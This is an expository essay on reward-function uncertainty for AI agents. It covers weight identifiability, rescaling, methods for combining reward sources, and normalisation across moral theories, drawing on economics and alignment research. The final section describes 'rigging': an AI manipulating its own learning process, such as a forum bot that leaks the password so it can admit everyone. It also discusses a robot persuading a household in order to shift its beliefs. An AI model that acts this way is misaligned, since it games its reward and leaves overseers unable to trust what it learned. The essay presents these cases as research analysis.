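Economists faced the same question about the weights in Harsanyi's theorem. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, build on a result of Peter Fishburn's. The weights are unique exactly when, for each member, there are two lotteries that this member ranks differently and everyone else is indifferent between. Ann and Bob meet this condition. Suppose a lottery gives scrubbing with probability 0.6 and the elaborate dinner with probability 0.4. Ann's expected utility is 6 for both this lottery and the simple dinner, while Bob's is 4 for the lottery and 6 for the simple dinner. If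 the two probabilities are swapped, only Ann ranks the lottery and the simple dinner differently. Now add a third person, Cleo, whose utility is the average of Ann's and Bob's. Cleo is indifferent between any two lotteries that Ann and Bob are both indifferent between, so there are infinitely many sets of weights.

Coulhon and Mongin prove that this condition holds exactly when no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Allowing a constant makes their requirement stricter than the one for mixtures. If the simple dinner scored 5 under both candidates, R2 would equal 10 − R1. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give (6, 4, 5), and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give (7, 3, 5). These averages differ, so a designer who knows the average can work out the weights. But both rank all lotteries exactly as R1 does, so somebody who sees only the robot's choices can't tell them apart.

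One remedy is to drop redundant members, giving them a weight of zero, until the remaining ones are independent. The remaining weights are then unique, but they depend on which members were dropped. Dropping R3 puts a weight of a half on each of R1 and R2, while dropping R1 puts all the weight on R3. Coulhon and Mongin call the argument that this makes no difference, because any such subset contains the same information, "slippery". Making it precise takes a principle of treating members alike, which has no meaning for a single fixed list of utilities. The choice also matters in practice if a robot can ask questions. A robot left with R1 and R2 will give up reward to ask which is right, but one left with R3 alone won't.

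In *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems*, Amarante (2017) later used a theorem by Robert Phelps about when a linear function has only one extension to obtain a necessary and sufficient condition for unique weights. The redundant triple shows how extensions relate to weights. The options' scores under R1, R2 and R3 are (10, 0, 5), (0, 10, 5) and (6, 6, 6). In every list, the third number is half the sum of the first two, so all the options, and all lotteries over them, lie on one plane. "Take half of the first number plus half of the second" and "take the third number" agree everywhere on that plane and disagree off it, so they are different extensions of the same linear function.

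### Rescaling

If the candidates are not fixed, there is much more freedom. The simplest change is to raise a candidate's probability and shrink its scores by the same factor, or the reverse:

0.5R1 + 0.5R2 = 0.8 × (0.625R1) + 0.2 × (2.5R2)

A robot with the mixture on the right is 80% sure that the household cares about cleanliness, but less is at stake if it does. Its candidate reward functions give scores of (6.25, 0, 3.75) and (0, 25, 15), and their weighted average is again (5, 5, 6).

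One might expect the difference to come out once the robot starts learning, since the two robots begin with different probabilities. It doesn't. Suppose the robot receives some evidence, and let L_i be the probability of that evidence if candidate i is right. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability p_i by L_i and then divides all of them by a common number Z, so that they add up to 1 again. After the evidence,

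expected reward of π = (1/Z) × sum over i of p_i × L_i × (expected reward of π under R_i)

Rescaling changes p_i and R_i but not their product, so every term of the sum stays the same as long as each candidate keeps its own L_i. Only Z changes, and since it is positive and the same for every policy, it does not affect which policy is best.

Suppose the household says "cleanliness", and its answers are right 80% of the time. The even-split robot now has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and its three options score 8, 2 and 6. The rescaled robot multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 and 0.2 by 0.2, divides by the total of 0.68, and becomes 94% sure of cleanliness. Its options score 5.88, 1.47 and 4.41, which are the other robot's scores divided by 1.36, so both robots scrub.

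They also agree on whether to ask in the first place. The value of asking is an average over the possible answers, and each answer counts in proportion to its probability, which is Z, so Z cancels. If the household always answers truthfully, the rescaled robot expects 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 25 = 10 from asking, before any penalty, exactly as the even-split robot does. (The penalty for a question is part of each candidate's score, so designers have to rescale it too. Otherwise the robots could disagree about whether to ask a second question after hearing the first answer.)

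The probabilities can be arbitrarily uneven. A robot can be 99% sure of cleanliness and still behave like the even-split robot if the food candidate is scaled to 50 times its original size and the cleanliness candidate to about half of its own.

Decision theorists know this as the problem of state-dependent utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that this distribution is unique only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't guarantee that, so choices alone don't reveal a person's beliefs. Without this assumption, any other distribution that gives every state a positive probability fits the same choices if we multiply the utilities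 in each state by the old probability divided by the new one.

Baccelli uses an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. If someone is indifferent between a dollar paid if the event happens and a dollar paid if it doesn't, they seem to think the event has a probability of 1/2. But they value a euro paid if the event doesn't happen twice as highly as a euro paid if it does. An observer who sees only the euro bets and treats a euro as a fixed amount of utility will therefore infer a probability of 1/3 that the event happens and 2/3 that it doesn't. The choices alone don't determine which currency should be treated as having fixed utility.

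Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, extended the result to learning by showing that the rescaled beliefs and utilities lead to the same choices after every possible observation. So a record of someone updating perfectly by Bayes' rule isn't enough to determine what they believed at the start. In a letter to Robert Aumann, quoted in Tsakas (2023), *Belief identification by proxy*, Savage called the original difficulty serious and added that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

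Later work has found ways to separate beliefs from utilities, which limits the argument above. One way is to recover Z. The even-split robot expects to hear "cleanliness" half the time, and the rescaled robot 68% of the time. Anyone who knows that figure, and that answers are right 80% of the time, can set 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) equal to it and solve for p, which gives 0.5 for the first robot and 0.8 for the second. The economist Drèze relies on outside figures of this sort, such as a weather office's probability that a storm will turn north. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, uses the frequency of people's choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other.

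Tsakas's method needs neither. Suppose a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. Her bets on his recovery don't reveal her beliefs, because money is worth more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. But suppose he is also in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug or the placebo. Her bets on which he got therefore do reveal her beliefs, provided each bet pays out only if he recovers or only if he doesn't. If she thinks he got the drug with probability 0.7 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't, his chance of recovery must be 1/3 for the two to average to 0.5. She therefore gives him a 20% chance of recovery on the placebo and 47% on the drug. The method still assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he got once the outcome is known, but this is easier to defend. Tsakas compares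 the approach to the use of instrumental variables in statistics.

Actions that change the probabilities can also reveal the difference between the two robots. Suppose the robot can persuade the household, and that doing so moves 10 percentage points of probability from food to cleanliness. The even-split robot would then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a best score of 6, the same as before, so it would be indifferent to persuading them. The rescaled robot would go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1. Its options would score 5.63, 2.5 and 4.88, so its best score would fall from 6 to 5.63, and it would not try to persuade them. Drèze built a theory of belief on actions with this kind of influence, and specialists long thought that beliefs could not be identified from choices alone without such actions. Baccelli disagrees, showing that choices can also identify beliefs under some other decision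 rules, such as judging each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions. His argument does not provide another way to identify the beliefs of an agent that maximises expected reward.

Unlike the economists, designers who wrote the robot's mixture know which probabilities they put in. But they can't use its behaviour as evidence that those probabilities are reasonable, because a robot with quite different ones could have behaved the same way. In Karni's example of what can go wrong, an employer knows an agent's preferences and updates them correctly as news arrives, but still designs a contract that fails because the employer was wrong about the agent's initial beliefs.

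### Recombining

Armstrong's other three mixtures replace the candidates in the even split with new ones built from both R1 and R2, so none of them is a rescaling of it. The difference affects the robot's behavior as soon as the robot can find out which candidate is right.

| Mixture | Best score under each candidate | Expected score after learning which is right | Gain over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
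| Even split | 10, 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Certain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Three-way | 10, 10, 6 | 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 | 2 |
| Stretched | 15, 15 | 15 | 9 |

If the penalty for asking a question is 3 points, the even-split and stretched robots ask, and the other two make the simple dinner at once. If the penalty is 5 points, only the stretched robot asks.

The gain from learning is never negative. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this for reward functions in general, because the best policy for a candidate does at least as well on that candidate as the policy that is best on average. The same inequality explains the order of the gains, because splitting a candidate into others that average to it keeps the mixture's average the same and never lowers the value of learning. Splitting half of the certain mixture's probability evenly between R1 and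 R2 gives the three-way mixture, and splitting the other half the same way gives the even split. R1 equals 0.75 × (1.5R1 − 0.5R2) + 0.25 × (1.5R2 − 0.5R1), and R2 is the mirror image, so splitting both gives the stretched mixture.

The designers can split further. If they put probability 1/2 on each of 10.5R1 − 9.5R2 and 10.5R2 − 9.5R1, the average is still (5, 5, 6), and the robot would give up 99 points to learn which is right. But the candidates 0.55R1 + 0.45R2 and 0.45R1 + 0.55R2 score the options (5.5, 4.5, 6) and (4.5, 5.5, 6). The simple dinner is best under both, so a robot that is unsure between them has no more reason to ask than one that is certain.

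Armstrong and colleagues show that two learning processes have the same value if their averages are equal after every complete history, including whatever the agent has learned by then. This is consistent with the table because Armstrong's four mixtures have the same average before the robot asks, but their averages can differ afterward. Once the robot has asked and heard that cleanliness matters, the even-split robot's average is (10, 0, 6) and the stretched robot's is (15, −5, 6).

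Their condition also shows how much depends on the reliability of the evidence. Suppose the household's answers to the stretched robot are right only 75% of the time. After hearing "cleanliness", that robot's average is

0.75 × (15, −5, 6) + 0.25 × (−5, 15, 6) = (10, 0, 6)

which is R1. After hearing "food" it is R2. Each answer comes up half the time, so this robot values the question at 4 points and acts on the answer exactly as an even-split robot does with a household that always tells the truth. A robot with extreme candidates and little trust in what people tell it can therefore be indistinguishable from one with moderate candidates that takes people at their word. Even the frequency of the answers, which exposed the rescaled robot, is no help here.

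### Choosing a mixture for an agent that will go on learning

Designers who expect the agent to learn therefore have to choose a whole distribution, which the average doesn't determine. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider a version of this choice in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but she nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from what people say will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from what people do will be confident that she prefers cake. At least one of these systems makes a bad assumption. Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods, but every reward function is very improbable under one source or the other, so the result is likely to be meaningless. Krasheninnikov et al. instead favor a broader distribution that reflects the conflict.

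They assume that the agent will act, learn more and act again. It can't do all its learning first, since nobody wants a household robot that has to find out how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. In their setting, a reward function is a list of weights on features of the situation, such as the price of a flight or the number of cakes. They set out four desiderata for the distribution:

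- It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source has got a few features wrong.
- It should include trade-offs between features that lie in between those of the two sources.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too, so that the agent can get on with the job. If both want soap in the washing-up, the robot needn't ask about soap.
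- The behaviour that each source recommends should come up about equally often.

Their example of the second is an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest that she prefers cheap ones, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Working out the scores gives:

| Flight | Speed matters | Price matters | Average |
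|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

An assistant that is certain that the average is correct books the five-hour flight and has no reason to ask. An assistant that assigns probability 1/2 to each source has the same average, but learning which source is right would raise its expected score from −35 to −18. It would therefore ask, and then book either the cheapest or the fastest flight, whatever Alice's actual trade-off.

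Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the distribution should give some probability to reward functions that favour each of the four flights. One way to do that is to spread the probability evenly over all the convex combinations of the two sources. The average is once more −5 per dollar and −5 per hour. The cheapest flight is then best with probability 12.5%, the five-hour flight with 46%, the two-hour flight with 22% and the fastest with 19%, and learning Alice's exact trade-off is worth about 5.6 points. The value of asking is lower than with two extreme candidates, but the answer can now lead to any of the flights, which shows that a high value of information is not in itself a sign of a good distribution. (With only two features, the convex combinations cover every trade-off in between. With more, the trade-offs all move together, and many combinations of them are missing.)

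When both sources count equally, five of the seven methods the study compares give the same average reward function, up to a constant factor: the plain sum, a normal distribution around the average, the convex combinations of the two sources, the feature-by-feature combinations from the first desideratum, and the convex combinations of those. The choice among these five would make no difference to an agent that had finished learning.

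The other two methods work with behaviour instead. Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) picks a proportion at random, simulates that share of runs with an agent that follows one source and the rest with an agent that follows the other, and then infers a single reward function that would explain all the runs. Repeating this gives a distribution over reward functions. An agent that follows any function in this distribution provably does no worse on the true reward than it would by following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is somewhat reassuring if one source is right, but offers little protection if both are badly wrong. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents for all the feature-by-feature combinations.

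The methods were tested in a small grid kitchen with a jar of flour. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. Planning for future learning takes a lot of computation, so the agent used a simpler rule, giving up some immediate reward to avoid actions that would reduce what it could later achieve under the reward functions in its distribution.

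In one test, one source gave cake 3 points, the other gave toast 3 points, and both gave pasta 1 point. In another, both sources favoured cake, one because the experimenters specified it and the other because a cake was already in the kitchen, presumably made by someone who wanted it.

| Method | Sources disagree: cake or toast | Sources agree: cake |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two sources | makes cake or toast | bakes the cake |
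| Normal distribution around the average | keeps the flour | doesn't bake it |
| Convex combinations of the sources | makes dough | bakes the cake |
| Feature-by-feature combinations | keeps the flour | bakes the cake |
| Convex combinations of those | keeps the flour | bakes the cake |
| MIRD | makes dough | bakes the cake |
| MIRD-IF | keeps the flour | bakes the cake |

The first five rows have the same average in each test, but the agent behaves differently across them. When the sources disagree, that average gives 1.5 to cake, 1.5 to toast and 1 to pasta, so pasta doesn't look best. But if each source is wrong about its own favourite, the right weights are 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and only pasta is worth making. The methods that allow for this case keep the flour. In any convex combination of the two sources, cake or toast scores at least 1.5, so an agent whose distribution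 includes only these combinations has no reason to protect the option of making pasta.

Whether keeping the flour is right depends on how the sources go wrong. The first desideratum favours keeping it, but the strict form of the third favours making dough, since neither source alone would have led to pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the test by both criteria and get opposite verdicts, so no method could have passed both.

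The normal distribution's failure is easier to judge. Its average weight for cake is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cake is bad. The agent refuses to bake because of that possibility, although neither source gave any sign that cake is bad.

In a final test, one source rewarded only toast, with 1 point, and the other rewarded only cake, with a value that varied from 0.01 to 0.7 points. The ideal behavior was to make dough and then wait. The plain sum always led the agent to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favor toast merely because its reward was larger, but they sometimes left the agent doing nothing because the inferred reward functions occasionally penalized dough.

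Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for most purposes, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward function. They think the feature-by-feature combinations work just as well if the agent only has to keep its options open. The agent in these tests never asked questions, so the results concern how cautiously it acts while waiting to learn more. The researchers leave the choice of questions to later work.

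## Why the weights depend on the scale of each reward function

The rescaled robot behaved like the even-split robot because its designers changed each candidate's probability along with its scores. Suppose they now triple R2, to (0, 30, 18), and leave both probabilities at one half. A robot that maximises R2 alone behaves as before, since tripling every score keeps all policies in the same order. But a robot that is unsure between the two candidates now averages 5 for scrubbing, 15 for the elaborate dinner and 12 for the simple one, so it switches to cooking the elaborate dinner.

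If we multiply R2 by any positive number k, the averages become 5, 5k and 3 + 3k, and the simple dinner is best only when k is between 2/3 and 1.5. So whether the designers score the elaborate dinner 10 or 30 determines what the robot does. They could not have learned which score to use by watching what a food-loving household prefers, because its preferences are the same either way.

### Which changes disturb a sum

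The table applies three changes to R2 and then averages the result with the original R1. The elaborate dinner remains the best option under R2 in every row.

| Change to R2 | New R2 (scrub, elaborate, simple) | Average with R1 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 7 to every score | (7, 17, 13) | (8.5, 8.5, 9.5) | simple dinner |
| Triple every score | (0, 30, 18) | (5, 15, 12) | elaborate dinner |
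| Lower only the simple dinner's score | (0, 10, 2) | (5, 5, 4) | scrubbing or elaborate dinner |

Adding a constant is harmless because it raises every policy's average by the same amount, as long as the agent's actions cannot alter the probabilities of the candidates. (A constant added to each step is another matter if runs can end early, because the agent then gains by dawdling.)

Potential shaping is also harmless, though this is harder to see. It is the standard name for the change, mentioned earlier, that uses an arbitrary number for each state. If Φ(s) is the number for state s, called its potential, the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ becomes

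R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 at the start of the evening, 4 once the vegetables are chopped and 0 when dinner is on the table. Chopping earns an extra 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. Serving earns an extra −4, which discounting shrinks to −3.6. The total is −1, or minus the potential of the starting state. The potentials in between always cancel in this way, so every run from the same start changes by the same amount, whatever the robot does on the way. Once we score whole runs, potential shaping is one more added constant.

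The last row of the table is the worst case. The new R2 has the same size and the same best option as the old one, but the simple dinner has dropped from a good second choice to a poor one. This changes the result of the sum, because a sum depends on how far every option falls short of the best one.

### What demonstrations and comparisons cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function would leave each of several kinds of data unchanged, even with an unlimited amount of it. The table gives their main results. None of these kinds of data provides any information about rewards for steps that can never happen.

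| Data | Changes it cannot reveal | Does it fix the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | anything that keeps the same actions optimal | no |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs less often when errors are worse | potential shaping, redistribution | yes, if the noise level is known |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | at least scaling and adding a constant | no |
| Preferences between lotteries over runs | scaling, adding a constant | no |
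| Comparisons of whole runs, with errors that are rarer when the gap is larger | adding a constant | yes, if the noise level is known |
| Numerical scores for whole runs | only changes that leave every run's score the same | yes |

Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward in each state the same. For example, if an oven lights 80% of the time, a robot could earn 10 when it lights and 0 when it doesn't, or 0 when it lights and 40 when it doesn't. Trying the oven is worth 8 on average either way, so the choice between the two versions affects neither the robot's best policy nor the expected value of any weighted sum. If the household then buys an oven that always lights, trying it is worth 10 under the first version and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose results have changed in probability,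 redistribution can give the new expected reward any value.

Demonstrations from a perfect expert are the least useful source for adding reward functions, because they cannot rule out any of the three changes to R2 in the earlier table. Two of those changes alter the robot's choice.

The noisy sources do better because an expert makes more mistakes when little is at stake than when much is, so we can infer the size of the stakes from the mistakes. But this works only if we know how noisy the expert is. An expert with scores three times as large and three times as much noise would produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy data rely heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that a human demonstrator is unlikely to follow the assumed form.

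If the scale of R2 is unknown, we can still determine which policy is best under R2, but not which is best under the average of R1 and R2. This problem is hard to avoid because the unknown scale factor can differ between candidates, as the definition of scaling in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that more experiments can remove from the ambiguity that none can. They let an experimenter watch an agent in many environments, and they show that if the experimenter may design the environments freely, a small number of them is enough to pin down the reward function up to a positive factor and a constant. In their setting each state has one reward, which rules out potential shaping except in the form of a constant.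 They regard what remains as a matter of units, like dollars and cents, and remove it by convention:

standard form of R = (R − min R) / (max R − min R)

In standard form, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30, 40) both become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when they have the same standard form.

Putting a single reward function in standard form loses nothing. But if designers add two standard forms, they assume that the gap between best and worst matters equally under both. Amin and Singh do not claim this, and the data they consider could not support it.

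### Rules for a common scale

The same problem arises in philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. One popular answer is to add up the values an option has under each theory, weighting each value by the probability that the theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents this way and point out that if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets undue weight. The problem also arises when the reward functions belong to different people. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) calls it crucial that a method for combining them give the same result when anyone's rewards are scaled or shifted, and criticises earlier methods that do not.

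A normalisation rule puts the candidates on a common scale before adding them. Since constants don't affect the choice, all that matters about a rule is the number by which it divides each candidate:

value of an option = sum over i of p_i × R_i(option) / d_i

Range normalisation, the rule implicit in Amin and Singh's standard form, sets d_i to the highest score minus the lowest. Variance normalisation sets it to the standard deviation of the scores. Mean–max normalisation uses the highest score minus the mean. Tripling R2 triples its divisor under all three rules, so the tripling cancels out.

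In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for normalizing by variance. Their guiding idea is "equal say", meaning that two theories with the same probability should have the same influence on decisions. They want to avoid what they call fanatical conclusions. Suppose somebody is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives 0.0001% probability to a view on which only a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives could justify a lie. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, the second theory determines the choice in nearly every case that involves lying.

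Range normalisation doesn't solve this problem. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a version of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that sorts every act into permissible or wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Because the second theory has only two levels, a single lie spans its whole range, and range normalisation treats that lie as equally bad as condemning ten billion people to agony. So Sophie must tell the truth, even if her probability for the strict theory is only 0.000001%. Dividing by the standard deviation instead gives such two-level theories less weight relative to theories with a few extreme outcomes and many middling ones.

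MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. One treats reward functions as points in space. A reward function that scores all options equally has no influence, and these indifferent reward functions form a straight line. For R1 = (10, 0, 6), the nearest point on that line is (5.33, 5.33, 5.33). A reward function's distance from the line is proportional to its standard deviation, so if distance measures influence, variance normalisation gives each reward function equal influence. This argument depends on using Euclidean distance, which they admit is not obviously right here. If we instead measure distance by the largest single difference, the same argument supports range normalisation.

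The other argument borrows from voting theory. If we know nothing about how a person's belief is spread over theories and move a little probability to one theory, the chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between their scores under that theory. The benefit of the reversal, measured by the theory's own scores, is the same gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. So giving each theory the same expected gain means giving their scores the same variance. I find this the better of the two arguments because it is based on what influence is for, but it still assumes that equal influence is the goal.

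 It also depends on which options go into the average, and that turns out to matter a great deal.

### An option that nobody would choose

When the options are scrubbing, the elaborate dinner and the simple dinner, R1 and R2 contain the same three numbers in a different order. Any of these rules therefore divides both by the same amount, and the robot makes the simple dinner. Armstrong calls this kind of exact symmetry the one clear and easy case. If we add a fourth option, in which the robot empties the bin over the kitchen floor, it scores −40 under R1 and 0 under R2, and no candidate ranks it above any other option.

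Range normalisation now divides R1 by 50 and R2 by 10. Scrubbing is worth 0.5, the elaborate dinner 0.9 and the simple dinner 0.76 (after setting each candidate's lowest score to 0), so the robot cooks the elaborate dinner. An option that it would never take has changed its choice between the others. The simple dinner survives only if R1's divisor is less than 1.5 times R2's, and the other rules fail that test too:

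| Rule | Divisors with three options (R1, R2) | Divisors with the bin (R1, R2) | Choice with the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10, 10 | 50, 10 | elaborate dinner |
| Variance | 4.1, 4.1 | 20.0, 4.2 | elaborate dinner |
| Mean–max | 4.7, 4.7 | 16, 6 | elaborate dinner |

A reader of Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objected to this, arguing that nobody should be able to rig the result against a theory by adding impossible outcomes that the theory rates as terrible and its rival rates as neutral. The reader also saw a possible reply, that a sensible compromise made before anyone knows which outcomes are possible shouldn't change when some turn out to be impossible.

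MacAskill and colleagues have an answer of this sort. They distinguish narrow rules, which use only the options in the present decision, from broad rules, which use all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely each was at the outset. Suppose the bin is an option on a fraction q of evenings. A broad range rule divides R1 by its expected range, 10 + 40q, and R2 by 10. If q is below one in eight, the robot then makes the simple dinner every evening, whether or not the bin is an option.

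Narrow rules have a worse defect: they can make an agent's choices cycle. Take three theories with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and three options X, Y and Z. The first theory scores them 0, 1 and 2, the second 2, 0 and 1, and the third 1, 2 and 0. When only two options are available, a narrow rule can use only which one each theory ranks higher. Y then beats X because the theories that rank it higher have a total probability of 0.7. Z beats Y with a total of 0.7, and X beats Z with 0.6.

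Broad rules avoid the cycle, but they need a probability for every decision the agent might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people will often be unable to apply such rules, but say their aim is to describe what makes a choice right, not to give a procedure. Robot designers do need a procedure, and they also have to decide what happens when the robot learns more about the decisions ahead. A reader of a later post by Armstrong, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, described an agent that normalises average utilitarianism (which ranks outcomes by average well-being) and total utilitarianism (which ranks them by the sum) while unsure how large the universe is. If the universe turns out to be larger than expected, nearly all of the agent's effort goes to total utilitarianism. Armstrong considered normalising separately for each possible size, noted that total utilitarianism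 would then get less weight in large universes, and left the matter open.

### Armstrong's rules

Armstrong worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and came to favour different rules. He starts from conditions that a rule ought to meet. Reversing a reward function should reverse its normalised form. Listing an option twice, or adding an observation that no candidate depends on, should make no difference. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* checks five rules against these conditions. Only range normalisation meets them all, although it is the rule that fails in Sophie's case.

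The divisor in mean–max normalisation has an attractive interpretation. It is the amount of reward that an agent would give up to learn its reward function if it knew nothing about that function and so acted at random. But the method fails the condition about duplicates. Suppose the designers list the elaborate dinner twice, once on white plates and once on blue. The mean of R1 falls to 4 and the mean of R2 rises to 6.5, so the divisors become 6 and 3.5, a ratio of 1.7. The robot then cooks the elaborate dinner because it was listed twice.

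The later post replaces the random policy with a "random dictator", which picks a candidate according to its probability and then does whatever is best under that candidate:

d_i = (best expected score under R_i) − (expected score under R_i of the random dictator)

In the robot's case, the random dictator scrubs half the time and cooks the elaborate dinner half the time. Its expected reward is 5 under each candidate, so both divisors are 5. They stay at 5 when we add the bin, which is best under neither candidate, and when we list the elaborate dinner twice. The robot makes the simple dinner in all three cases.

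Armstrong himself found the flaw in this rule, which counts each candidate's probability twice. If R1 has probability p, the random dictator scrubs with probability p, so R1's divisor is 10(1 − p) and R2's is 10p. After multiplying by the probabilities, R1's weight relative to R2's is the square of p/(1 − p). At p = 0.58, the plain average favours the simple dinner, but this rule makes the robot scrub. Armstrong was unsure how serious the problem is.

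### Is the scale a value judgement?

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli both suspected that any such normalisation rule is arbitrary. Sepielli asked why we should equalise the highest and lowest scores across theories rather than, say, the highest score and the mean. MacAskill and colleagues answer that some rules are worse than others. Mean–max normalisation treats a theory with a few terrible outcomes differently from its mirror image, a theory with a few wonderful ones, and they see no reason for the difference.

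A deeper objection is that some theories may have higher stakes than others. A theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can, so it has no claim to equal influence. If R1 describes a household that is mildly fussy about crumbs and R2 one that will go hungry, scaling R1 up to match R2 misrepresents both. MacAskill and colleagues report that they disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories truly compare. They defend it more confidently as a way to limit fanaticism, or as a fallback where no true comparison exists.

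The alternative is to set the exchange rate directly, by finding something on which the candidates agree and matching them there. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) observe in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* that this is easier for candidates of similar kinds. But the choice of matching point can determine which candidate wins. If we match average and total utilitarianism on worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism wins almost every real decision, because it multiplies the stakes by billions of people. If we match them on worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism wins almost every time.

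Ecoffet and Lehman tried to do without a scale. In their Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a run, and the agent multiplies the votes by the theories' probabilities. The result doesn't depend on the units of the reward functions. However, the method can ignore how much is at stake, and it can't choose an action that no theory ranks first, however good a compromise it would be, such as the simple dinner in the household robot example.

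So a designer can't avoid the judgement by choosing a formula. Range and variance normalisation both make the two households' concerns count equally over some list of options, and somebody has to choose the list. Setting the exchange rate by hand at least lets others see the judgement and dispute it. Rules such as variance normalisation are most useful when nobody knows even roughly what the rate should be, and then mainly to stop a candidate from dominating only because of its units.

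### Where to take the average

Dietrich and Jabarian assume that the scores are already comparable and ask what we should average. They note that for the ordinary weighted sum, only differences in score need to be comparable across candidates, so added constants do no harm. But the ordinary sum is only one of several ways to take an expected value when both the facts and the values are uncertain.

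In their example, two ways of valuing options are equally probable, and both are so risk-averse that an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1. Option 1 leads for certain to an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and one worth 0 on both. Each option therefore gives an even chance of 4 or 0, but the uncertainty is about values in option 1 and about facts in option 2.

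| What we average | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each valuation's rating of the option (the ordinary sum) | 2 | 1 |
| The value of each final outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Each valuation's rating of the overall chance of 4 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each valuation's rating of the chances that remain once the facts are known | 1 | 2 |

The ordinary sum penalises uncertainty about facts but not uncertainty about values. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the methods agree in every case only if the agent is certain that the correct value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes.

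Reward functions that score complete histories meet that condition, because a policy's expected reward is an average over histories. Taking square roots of the scores, as for the household that dreads a score of 0, makes the robot's choice less sensitive to scale. The robot then keeps making the simple dinner until the designers multiply R2's original scores by nearly 12, whereas 1.5 was enough before. But adding a constant to the original scores can now change the robot's choice, because it raises the square roots of low scores more than those of high scores.

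## When the agent's actions affect which reward function it learns

So far, the household robot has learned which candidate is right by asking, and the household's answer has not depended on how it asked. But an agent that acts among people can also change the answer. Armstrong's post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (wireheading means taking over one's own reward signal) describes a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who are entitled to enter, judged by whether they know the password. If the bot can only ask for the password, it learns a fact about each user. But if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then admit them all.

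### Learning processes and the value of a policy

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process, written ρ, as a rule that assigns a probability distribution over reward functions to each complete history. P(R | h, ρ) is the probability that R is the right reward function, given that the run produced h. The definition is deliberately broad. In Armstrong's companion post, *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death. A rule under which the AI asks somebody is a learning process, and so is a rule under which it writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to provide, and takes what is written there as the truth.

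Each complete history has its own average reward function:

e(h) = sum over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R

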